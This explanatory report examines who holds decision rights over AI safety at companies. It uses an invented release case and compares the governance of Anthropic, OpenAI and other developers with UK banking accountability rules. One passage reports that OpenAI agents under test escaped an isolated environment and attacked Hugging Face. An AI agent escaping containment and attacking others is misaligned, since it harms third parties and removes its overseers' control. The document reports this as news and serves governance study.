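# How organisations assign and assess responsibility for AI safety

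## What it means to be responsible for AI safety in a company

AI safety work in a company aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system acts in ways its makers did not intend. Much of this work falls to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but a bank or hospital that only uses such a model has some of it too. Each company has to decide who is responsible for it. The company can appoint an officer, set up a committee, assign the work to the board, tell all staff that safety is everyone's job, or do all of these at once. People disagree about which of these arrangements changes what a company does, especially when the safe choice is expensive.

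### One release decision

Northmere, an invented company, has trained a new model and plans to start selling access to it in three weeks. Tests suggest that the model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems, and someone has to decide whether to release it.

A testing team runs the tests. The invented case loosely follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy of April 2025 that the company was rewriting in August 2026. The framework provides for automated tests, with a threshold score, set in advance, that indicates a possibly dangerous level of capability. It also provides for slower "deep dives", in which human experts probe the model or outside specialists evaluate it. At Northmere, the automated score is just above the threshold. The outside experts have a week with the model, and with a good deal of their help it breaks into two of ten practice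 targets.

Someone now has to interpret this result, because two out of ten could mean a weak model or a strong one that the experts had not yet learned to use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and reports that the company has counted a threshold as crossed when it could not rule this out. A company that waited for proof of a crossing would treat Northmere's results as a pass. The interpretation matters because OpenAI's policy requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the "High" level. Northmere's head of testing writes that the model has probably crossed the threshold.

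Her report goes to an advisory group of six senior staff, who review it and make a recommendation that the person they advise can overrule. The group is modelled on one at OpenAI, which can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision. Northmere's group finds the safeguards too weak and wants the company to hold the model back until a monitor can catch attacks in progress. The monitor would take two months to build.

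The chief executive holds the decision right, the recognised power to approve, delay or stop something. If he releases the model on schedule, to a limited set of customers and with a cruder monitor, the advisory group can object but cannot stop him. Northmere also has a board safety committee, a group of directors assigned to oversee that subject. The committee can overrule him if the board gave it the power to reverse his decision and someone tells its members in time. If it may only receive reports, it will read about the release afterwards.

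Some months later, internal audit staff, who report to the board and not to the managers they check, examine whether the controls work. They check whether the tests ran as planned, whether the promised monitor exists and whether anybody answers its alarms. They do not judge whether the release was wise. Outsiders can do some of this checking too. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four independent evaluators access to its internal models and systems.

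Northmere should have written all of this down in advance in its safety framework, the published policy in which a frontier developer sets out which risks it tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who decides. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists internal and external oversight among their shared features, along with conditions for halting development. But when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they found that most use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like a pause, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Companies have a reason to prefer loose wording, because a Californian law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's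 own framework, and "we may consider a delay" is much harder to violate than "we will delay the release". Stelling and colleagues note, however, that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

### Who the owner is

Northmere still lacks a named owner, meaning a person, identified by post or name, who must answer for whether a safety goal is met. The head of testing is responsible only for the tests, and the advisory group only for its advice. The chief executive is responsible for safety along with everything else in the company.

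The most detailed official scheme for filling this gap is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for companies with the most advanced models. The code is voluntary. It offers one way of meeting obligations under the EU's AI Act, which the Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The chapter describes a division of the work that will normally count as compliance:

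| Role in the chapter | Who would hold it at Northmere |
|---|---|
| Oversight | The board's safety committee |
| Ownership: managing the risk | The head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer who does not also run research or product |
| Assurance: telling the board whether the controls are adequate | The head of internal audit |

In this scheme, the owner is the executive whose business produces the danger, rather than the safety chief, as many readers will expect. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, came to a similar view after talking to practitioners about non-financial risk. It found that ownership works best with the decision-makers closest to where the risk arises, with expert challenge from a separate team. The head of product sets the launch date and can move it, but also has the most to gain from keeping it, so the scheme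 adds an independent executive. When two people agree that a company needs "an accountable executive for safety", one may mean the owner and the other the independent executive.

### Doing, answering and being punished

The word "responsible" also has several meanings, which may apply to different people. The engineer who runs Northmere's test suite is responsible for running it. The owner answers for the result, including the parts that other people did. If the board asks why the company thought the model was safe to sell, saying that the testing team was late does not excuse the owner. Being responsible can mean being punished after a failure, too, which may happen to neither the engineer nor the owner.

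Two lawsuits against OpenAI show that responsibility for AI safety can be placed far from the person who made the decision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the attack on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called it the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. OpenAI answered that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The suit names two OpenAI entities and includes 100 placeholders for parties that the state may name later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. In June, Florida had sued both the company and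 its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT's users, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports.

Penalising a company does not establish who inside it should have acted. A suit against a chief executive identifies a person, but a prosecutor chooses that person after the event. The owner of a goal has to be responsible for it earlier, while they can still change the outcome. This responsibility also has to be somewhat separate from punishment, because people who expect to be punished for every bad result have a reason not to report near misses, which the owner needs to know about.

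### Why the job is hard to assign

Northmere's finance department can quickly estimate what a two-month delay would cost, but nobody can estimate the cost of an attack that the delay might prevent. The person responsible for safety therefore has to protect a goal that colleagues have good reasons to put off. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its safety requirements slow model releases. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. In the Florida case, the state Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman prioritised speed to market over users' safety. That is one side's claim in a dispute, but any company with competitors would face the same temptation.

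The work is also spread across many teams. At Northmere, one group chose the training data, another taught the model to use software tools, the security staff guard the files that contain it, and the product team decides who gets access. Even if each team does its part properly, the release can still be dangerous. For example, the testers might examine the model without a tool that the product team attaches a week later, with no one responsible for assessing the whole. FMSB describes the same difficulty in finance, where problems may persist or recur if responsibility is spread over teams and nobody is accountable from end to end. Its account is based on what practitioners reported rather than on measurements, but it fits the Northmere case well.

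The owner's success is also hard to measure. A sales director can point to sales, but a year without harm after Northmere's release could mean that the safeguards worked, that nobody tried to misuse the model, or that the company was lucky. Older high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that frontier AI may allow much less of this learning, because some possible harms are irreversible or global. Companies therefore have to judge an owner by indirect measures, such as whether the tests ran and whether somebody answered the alarms, although all of these can look fine while the danger grows.

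### Training people or changing their jobs

Suppose Northmere's board wants the next release to go better than the last one. It could send every engineer and manager on a course about how attackers misuse models, or it could change who must do what without trying to change what people know.

The sociologists Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, drew this distinction for workplace diversity, where companies had tried both approaches. Diversity training tries to make managers aware of their biases. A structure of responsibility, as the three call it, is a plan, post or committee that gives a goal to particular people, who set targets and monitor progress. Northmere's version might be a plan with a date and a name against each safeguard, a full-time safety officer, or a monthly committee from several departments.

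These remedies rest on different ideas of what went wrong. Training makes sense if people would act differently once they knew or noticed more. The case for responsibility structures goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that executives who want to achieve a specialised goal must appoint specialists and give them authority. Another reason, from later research on organisations, is that workers tend to ignore newly announced goals and keep their old routines, because they have too much to take in or have come to value the old way. The resulting gap between a company's formal policy and its daily practice is called decoupling. Kalev and colleagues give the example of university departments that advertise jobs openly while their heads still ask friends for names. An example at Northmere would be a product team that always sends the advisory group its papers the night before launch.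 Kalev and colleagues expected more decoupling where a goal is "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility".

The line between the two approaches is not always clear. Some employers rate managers on their diversity record, which could count as assigning responsibility. Kalev and colleagues group these ratings with training because they see ratings as feedback meant to correct a manager's judgement, which doesn't make the goal anyone's main job. That grouping is debatable, but it means that "accountability" in this research can refer to scoring managers or to giving someone the work, and a result about the first may not hold for the second.

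Diversity programmes offer useful lessons for AI safety because they share part of the problem. In both cases, line managers have to fit the goal in between production quotas and financial targets, and many companies adopted it under pressure from regulators. Diversity programmes also have a long record. Kalev and colleagues combined annual federal workforce reports from 708 private workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with a survey of when each workplace had adopted which programme, to see what followed. The official instructions are similar too. American rules told government contractors to put a staff member in charge of the diversity plan, with authority, resources and access to top management. The European Commission wants those responsible for AI risk to have staff, money, information and computing power. Other compliance programmes that try to get employees to follow rules that slow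 them down are useful for much the same reason.

The comparison is limited because no one can count the disasters that a safeguard prevented, whereas an employer can count the women among its managers every year. Some AI failures might also not allow a second attempt, while an employer that promotes unfairly this year can do better next year. So this research is good evidence on whether an organisation attends to a goal once someone is responsible for it, but poor evidence on whether that person could recognise a dangerous model.

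### Four views and four questions

Some people want one named person to answer for safety, with the power to delay a release, because they expect a goal shared by everyone to be neglected when it becomes expensive. Others would split the work between those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks and those who audit both (the "three lines" model), because a single owner can be wrong or compromised without anyone noticing. Advocates of training and a shared safety culture point out that people far below any officer or committee make many dangerous choices, so ordinary staff must be able to spot problems and willing to speak up. Sceptics think internal arrangements are for show unless regulators, courts or other outsiders can penalise a company for ignoring them.

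Four questions divide them:

- How long do the effects of training last once the course is over?
- Do officers, committees and plans change results, or mainly the paperwork?
- Have AI companies' own arrangements held when safety was costly?
- How can anyone tell whether the responsibility that a company has assigned is real?

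## Who decides and who can object at AI companies now

Real frontier developers divide the roles in the Northmere case in different ways. Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with a safety officer, and an outside trust appoints most of the board. OpenAI's chief executive can decide without his safety advisers' agreement, but a committee of the non-profit that controls the company can halt a release. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published much less, and it is hard to tell who makes the final decision there.

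### Anthropic's officer and chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and had amended it four times by 8 July. The July version requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for implementing the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, checks that major contracts fit the policy, monitors whether the safety work has enough resources and decides how to interpret unclear wording in the policy. Staff can report suspected breaches to the officer.

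This post comes close to making a named person responsible for whether the models are safe, but the officer's stated responsibility covers only the policy. An officer could follow every procedure and still approve a model that does serious harm. The policy also doesn't specify whom the officer reports to, or bar the officer from running a research or product team at the same time. The European Commission's chapter would separate those jobs.

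Anthropic makes its largest decisions through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each one covers what the company's models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Internal specialists draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the officer, who together decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead.

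The board and the trust receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism promptly after the chief executive's approval. Under the 2025 version of the policy, such decisions went to them before the company moved forward, according to a Future of Life Institute comparison of company frameworks. Directors who object now have to reverse a decision the chief executive has already made, whereas before they could ask for a delay.

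Anthropic has no published rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Since the policy requires both to make the determination, a refusal by either should be enough to block a release. In practice, a lot would depend on whether the officer reports to the chief executive and how easily the chief executive could appoint a replacement.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so several releases could fall between two reports. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it has to publish a separate analysis of it. The officer still has a general duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions, but the full sequence of draft, criticism, joint decision and notice to the board applies only to the reports.

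The chief executive and the officer can't decide by themselves in one situation. Suppose Northmere's rivals already sell models that are just as good at breaking into computer systems. Northmere could argue that its own release adds little danger, because an attacker would otherwise use a rival's model. Anthropic calls this argument a marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

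It makes sense to require more approval here, since any company in a race can use its competitors to justify going ahead. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high even as it proceeds. The board and the trust would then be approving a release that the company itself regards as part of a dangerous situation. The requirement is weak because the policy doesn't name anyone independent to judge whether the argument is playing a "major role".

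Other people can object but cannot stop anything. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and staff can report possible breaches anonymously. They can choose who receives their report, and the options include an executive who does not report to the officer. At least one director receives any complaint about the officer's conduct. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports made by staff about possible breaches or the officer's conduct.

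Outside reviewers can object in public. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the published version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It receives the report within a week of the board and the trust, and has 30 days to comment. Its criticism may well arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier but has not promised to.

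### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The directors have a lot of discretion in how they do this. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company set up the trust to give directors a reason to take the public purpose and the interests of affected people seriously.

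Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists the other trustees in July 2026 as Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuellar and Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

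The Trust's main power is to appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to the change log in Anthropic (2026), an April amendment also let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. The board must also consult the trustees before it changes the safety policy.

When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its seven co-founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that a separate company, Founder LLC, holds one special share that carries all of those votes, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Buyers of ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they own in total.

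Public investors can't use their votes to force Anthropic to release a model faster, but they can sell their shares, which would lower the value of the decision-makers' own holdings. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), each co-founder, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. The trustees have no such stake, but they are much less directly involved in the release decision than Amodei is.

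The chief executive and the officer might approve a release that the trustees think is reckless. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the share prospectus describes no power for the trustees to dismiss him directly. They could ask for an outside review, which might take a month. They could also press the four directors they appointed to intervene, and replace any who refused. The new majority could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This is a serious threat over a year, but a company like Northmere, with three weeks until launch, might have released the model before the trustees had finished.

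The founders can dissolve the Trust if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a powerful model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. The unanimity requirement gives the trustees some protection, since a single founder who sided with them could block dissolution. That protection is weaker if the founders mostly agree with each other, which is likely among people who started a company together and still run it.

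Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law points out that the founders helped select the first trustees, which he thinks could either preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. He calls the whole arrangement a gamble on the character of five people (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

The board has a committee for safety and risk. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its current members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's safety policy gives the approvals described above to the whole board and gives this committee no separate power over releases. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the board's nominations committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require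 independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls the board, even though the Trust's control is meant to make the board more independent.

Once most of the founders have left and their special voting share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so that an outsider who bought up shares could not replace the whole board at once.

Anthropic's prospectus describes these voting rights in detail but is much less clear about who decides on releases. Stokel-Walker could not tell from it who has the final say over a powerful and potentially dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The July safety policy mostly settles this by giving the decision to the chief executive and the officer. But the same two people propose changes to that policy, which the board can approve after consulting the Trust.

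### OpenAI's advisers and its non-profit

At OpenAI, more of the power to stop a release lies outside the business. Internally, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and Sam Altman or someone he designates decides. This is the model for Northmere's internal process.

OpenAI's preparedness team, for example, tested the 2025 model GPT-5 with help from outside assessors and reported the results to the advisory group. The group concluded that one version had reached the "High" threshold, so the preparedness team wrote a second report, on the safeguards, which outside specialists had tried to break.

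The Head of Preparedness leads this team and has a lot of influence over which tests the company runs and how it presents the results. The head is also a natural person to blame if a dangerous ability goes unnoticed. But OpenAI's framework, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, gives the head no right to decide on a release. Anthropic's senior safety officer has more formal power, because that officer shares in the final decision.

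Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) wanted OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the advisory group, which would give the group a veto. Altman could still influence who sits on it, because its members are OpenAI staff. But he would at least have to replace members before he could ignore the group, and others in the company would notice.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business, provides the stronger check. OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general the same month. Stokel-Walker reports that, under its terms, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, while Anthropic's Trust can do so for four out of seven. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also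 require changes to safety procedures, up to halting the release of a model.

The committee can do this even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. At Northmere, a committee with this power could have stopped the release if its members thought it too dangerous, without first proving that two out of ten practice targets counted as a crossing. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed a board committee to reverse a decision, but OpenAI can change that framework by itself, unlike an agreement with the state's attorney general.

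However, the committee depends on the company it is supposed to restrain for information about the process and the decisions. Outsiders have little way of checking how well this works because, as the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, companies don't have to make very much public.

Aprill also worries because many of the Foundation's directors sit on the commercial company's board, and she finds it hard to believe that the prospect of profits won't sway them. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, so a delay that lowers the company's value also lowers the value of the Foundation's assets. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable stake, because its special share carries no right to profits.

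OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, as a director. He also attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. This gives the Foundation someone who can follow a technical argument about a model and hear the commercial discussion without owing the business a director's duty. He can't stop a release on his own, and the committee can use its powers only if enough of its members agree. There is much less public evidence about whether anyone has used these powers when doing so was expensive than about whether they exist.

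### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The other large American developers have also published safety frameworks, but it is much harder to find a decision-maker in them.

Under Google DeepMind's framework of early 2025, bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google-wide Trust and Compliance Council would review and approve the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold. The AGI Safety Council would also check periodically how the framework was working. Because the framework named these councils only as examples, a manager could not tell from it whose approval a particular model needed.

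By July 2026 Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. The Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body could halt a release independently of the company's executives, and recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer. Google may well have a clear answer internally, but staff elsewhere, customers and regulators can't hold a council to its duty if they can't tell what that duty is.

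Meta comes closer to a proper decision process. Under its July 2025 framework, research and product teams review the risk that remains after testing, and a group from several disciplines joins them when needed. A "leadership team" then approves the release, asks for more tests or stops it. Meta does not disclose who belongs to this team, so the decision could rest with Mark Zuckerberg or with a vice-president responsible for the product. The framework also has no internal or external audit function. Meta has since published a fuller version, but the Institute's reviewers still asked for a way to audit it.

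xAI has an unusual mixture. Its risk management framework of August 2025 assigns owners to particular risks and makes them responsible for reducing those risks, which is more than Google DeepMind or Meta offered at the time. But xAI does not define how it reaches a decision to release a model, and it identifies no body to oversee the risk owners. The company also allows that a model's benefits may outweigh the risks that a test has revealed. Without a named person to weigh the two, a bad test result doesn't lead to any particular decision. The Future of Life Institute came to much the same view in July 2026, when it found no procedure at xAI that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

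Microsoft has published its Frontier Governance Framework, which METR lists in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Institute did not include Microsoft in either of its comparisons.

Companies outside this group often have no published framework. The Institute found none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud in late 2025, and in July 2026 it was still asking all three, as well as France's Mistral, to publish one along with a governance structure. Z.ai does have a formal policy of telling a regulator when a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. The policy involves a regulator at a point where many American frameworks rely on the company's executives, but it leaves open who at Z.ai would stop the release.

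The table compares the American companies. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI combine their 2025 frameworks with the Institute's July 2026 findings.

| Company | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides on a release | Who else can stop it | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal specialists, through the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; where marginal risk is a major argument, the board and the Trust must both approve | What happens if the two disagree |
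| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | How much the committee learns, and when |
| Google DeepMind | Several councils | Not clear | No body known to be independent of executives | Which council must approve what |
| Meta | Research and product teams, sometimes with a review group | A "leadership team" | Nobody identified | Who is on the team |
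| xAI | Owners of particular risks | Not defined | Nobody identified | How test results affect the decision |
| Microsoft | Not in the Institute's comparisons | Not in the Institute's comparisons | Not in the Institute's comparisons | – |

A blank in this table is weak evidence about safety, because a company with no published committee might have a cautious chief executive who listens to his engineers, and a company with four committees might ignore them all. But the blanks do make it harder for employees to know how to object. An engineer at Meta who thinks a model is dangerous can't learn from published documents who must hear the argument before the release, whereas an engineer at Anthropic can find the two people in the company's policy.

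### Companies that mainly use AI

A bank that buys a frontier model to sort loan applications has to decide which tasks to give it, who checks its answers and when to switch it off. Like most companies, it never has to decide whether to release such a model. It has much less information about the model than the developer does, because it did not train it and usually can't examine how it works.

The bank could give these decisions to a chief AI officer. People would then have one place to take complaints, but the same executive may also be responsible for getting the whole bank to use more AI, which creates the conflict that the European Commission's chapter tries to avoid. A steering committee with members from several departments would see more of the problem. But its members also have their own departments to run, and if the committee approves a bad use of AI, it may be hard to find anyone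 personally responsible. Many banks would find it easiest to add AI to the work of the legal or privacy team, which already knows how to check a new system against the rules. Lawyers can judge whether the bank may use applicants' data, but they are less likely to notice that the model gives different answers to the same application.

Interviews suggest that companies often leave it unclear who is responsible for AI. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, held hour-long structured interviews with fifteen people who worked with AI in Ireland and the UK. Their employers ranged in size from a few dozen staff to more than 100,000, and all already used AI in their core business. Ten interviewees described departments that worked in isolation and did not communicate well. Ten also wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and the researchers list unclear ownership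 of compliance among the main problems.

The bank's data team, for example, might assume the lawyers checked the supplier's safety claims when they signed the contract, while the lawyers assume the data team tested the model. Thirteen interviewees also described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks, which leaves little time to discover such mistakes.

Three people mentioned that companies were forming AI councils or steering committees, and all three were among the ten who wanted clearer responsibility. With so few people, this could easily be a coincidence, but it fits the worry that a committee can bring departments together without deciding which of them has to act.

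Another three saw the provider or developer of the AI system as accountable for it, which is a tempting answer for a company that can't inspect the model. All three, along with seven others, said that companies had to trust their suppliers to comply without being able to check. If the bank treats the developer as the owner, it is relying on a release decision that it did not see, and in several cases it could not find out who made that decision.

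These figures can't show how common any arrangement is. McCormack and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, and the figures include only people who raised a subject themselves, not others who would have agreed if asked. The sample contains no machine learning engineers, who might have had a clearer idea of who tests the models. The interviews are more useful for describing the kind of confusion that came up among both executives and middle-ranking staff, in technical and non-technical jobs.

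## The case for one named person who answers for safety

In the bank that uses a frontier model, the lawyers and the data team each assume the other has checked the model. Some people would fix this by giving the whole job to one person, writing down what they have to achieve, and telling everyone who they are.

### Why shared goals lose

The safeguards at Northmere could be late even if everyone wants the monitor built. A late launch would count against particular people, but a late monitor would count against the company in general, so everyone has a reason to work on the launch first.

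In the early twentieth century, Max Weber described how modern administrations deal with this problem. Officials had once handled public business as a sideline. A bureaucracy instead gives each office a fixed area of work, a trained person who does it full time, and the authority to give the orders the work requires. In 2001, a newly appointed diversity manager at a technology company gave Kalev and colleagues a similar reason for the post, saying that the company had grown and realised it needed someone "to really pay attention" to the subject.

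An organisation can easily follow only half of Weber's advice. Northmere, for example, could hire an excellent expert on cyberattacks but give them no authority, so that the product team reads their memos only after the launch. Or it could give the authority to a senior executive who has only twenty minutes a week for the subject.

Weber was mainly concerned with getting the work done, while the political theorist Dennis Thompson asked who should answer when it goes wrong. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he described the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to judge officials by what they personally contributed, and to excuse them if they acted under compulsion or couldn't reasonably have known better. Whoever is at the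 top may not have known about the problem, and blaming everyone makes it hard to tell the official who caused the harm from the one who tried to prevent it.

Suppose criminals use Northmere's model to break into a hospital. The testers wrote that the model had "probably" crossed the threshold, the advisory group only gives advice, the product team attached a new tool after the tests, and the chief executive read a summary. Each has a fairly good excuse. An owner appointed in advance could not say that putting these facts together was someone else's job. But by Thompson's standard, the owner would still be excused if nobody passed on the test results or the chief executive had already made the decision. His argument therefore supports naming an owner only if that person gets the information and has some power to act on it.

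### The British rules for senior bankers

The UK has built the fullest legal version of this idea, for finance. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016, in response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, then expanded to insurers in 2018 and about 48,000 other firms in December 2019. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes the regime as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability. Two regulators run it: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave.

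The regulators publish a list of "prescribed responsibilities", such as overseeing the firm's defences against financial crime, and the firm must give each one to a senior manager. Every senior manager has a written statement of what they answer for, and larger firms also keep a map of how the statements fit together. A regulator must approve senior managers before they start. Firms must certify every year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs, and basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone.

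Managers have a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent their firm from breaking the rules in the area they manage. If a breach occurs there, the regulator can act against the manager, but only if it can show that he or she failed to do what someone in that post could reasonably have been expected to do.

At Northmere, the head of product's statement might cover whether a model's safeguards match its capabilities at release. After the attack on the hospital, an investigator would ask whether the head of product had read the test report, asked what two out of ten meant, paid for the monitor and objected in writing. A head of product who had asked for the two-month delay and been overruled would have a good defence. The investigator would then turn to the chief executive, whose statement would cover the decision to go ahead.

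British regulators have used the rules in much this way. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved to a new IT platform over one weekend. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* recounts that online, telephone and mobile banking failed almost immediately. The PRA investigated the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, starting from his statement of responsibilities, and fined him £81,620. According to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly managed and supervised the supplier it had outsourced the IT work to. Many people at TSB must have dealt with that supplier, but the written statement would have made it hard for Abarca to say that supervising it was someone else's job.

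### What ten years of the regime have shown

The PRA's official evaluation, published in December 2020, was favourable. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), it found that senior people took more responsibility for their actions and that firms and the regulator could hold them to account more easily. About 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* notes that the regulator also found some unintended effects, including less diversity in recruitment.

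The 95% figure is weak evidence. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that it comes from 120 firms, less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 that the PRA regulates. Those firms were also answering their own regulator about its rules. Reid's interviewees all asked to remain anonymous because they found the subject so sensitive, which suggests that firms might not have been frank in the survey. The survey also can't show how the same managers would have behaved without the regime.

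The FCA and PRA have punished very few senior managers. The FCA had opened 34 investigations involving a senior manager by September 2020. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* later put the total at 68 since 2017. The FCA had closed about half of these and issued final notices against two people. When the PRA fined Hunter, a former bank chief executive, it was the third time that either regulator had successfully acted against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, according to JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined*.

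The PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervision, as Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) explains. A supervisor who is worried about a bank's IT can look up who is responsible and call that person before anything fails. If this works, it prevents cases that would otherwise reach enforcement, so a sceptic can't conclude from the number of fines alone that senior managers have little to fear. But the benefit depends heavily on a regulator with enough staff to make the calls. A company that copied only the written statements would benefit much less.

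The government is now cutting the regime back and aims to halve its burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded from ten years' experience that several of the legal requirements brought no further improvement in governance or conduct. Firms complained most about the yearly certificates, which several described as a formality. In October 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish certification, which covers about 139,000 people. According to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026), the FCA expects the full package to cut firms' annual compliance costs of £434.5 million by about 53%, with £133 million of the saving coming from certification. The regulators hope to make the changes in the second half of 2027, but they first need a new law, which Parliament had not yet passed on 20 November 2026, according to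 Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026).

The reforms would keep the named senior managers and their duty to take reasonable steps. This is some support for naming a few people at the top, since ministers and regulators chose to keep that part while looking for things to cut. The support isn't strong, because most of the 58 responses to the Treasury came from firms that pay for the regime and their trade associations, and the reforms are meant to help growth as well as to remove rules that don't work. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) adds that the regulators accept that a lighter burden may bring more risk.

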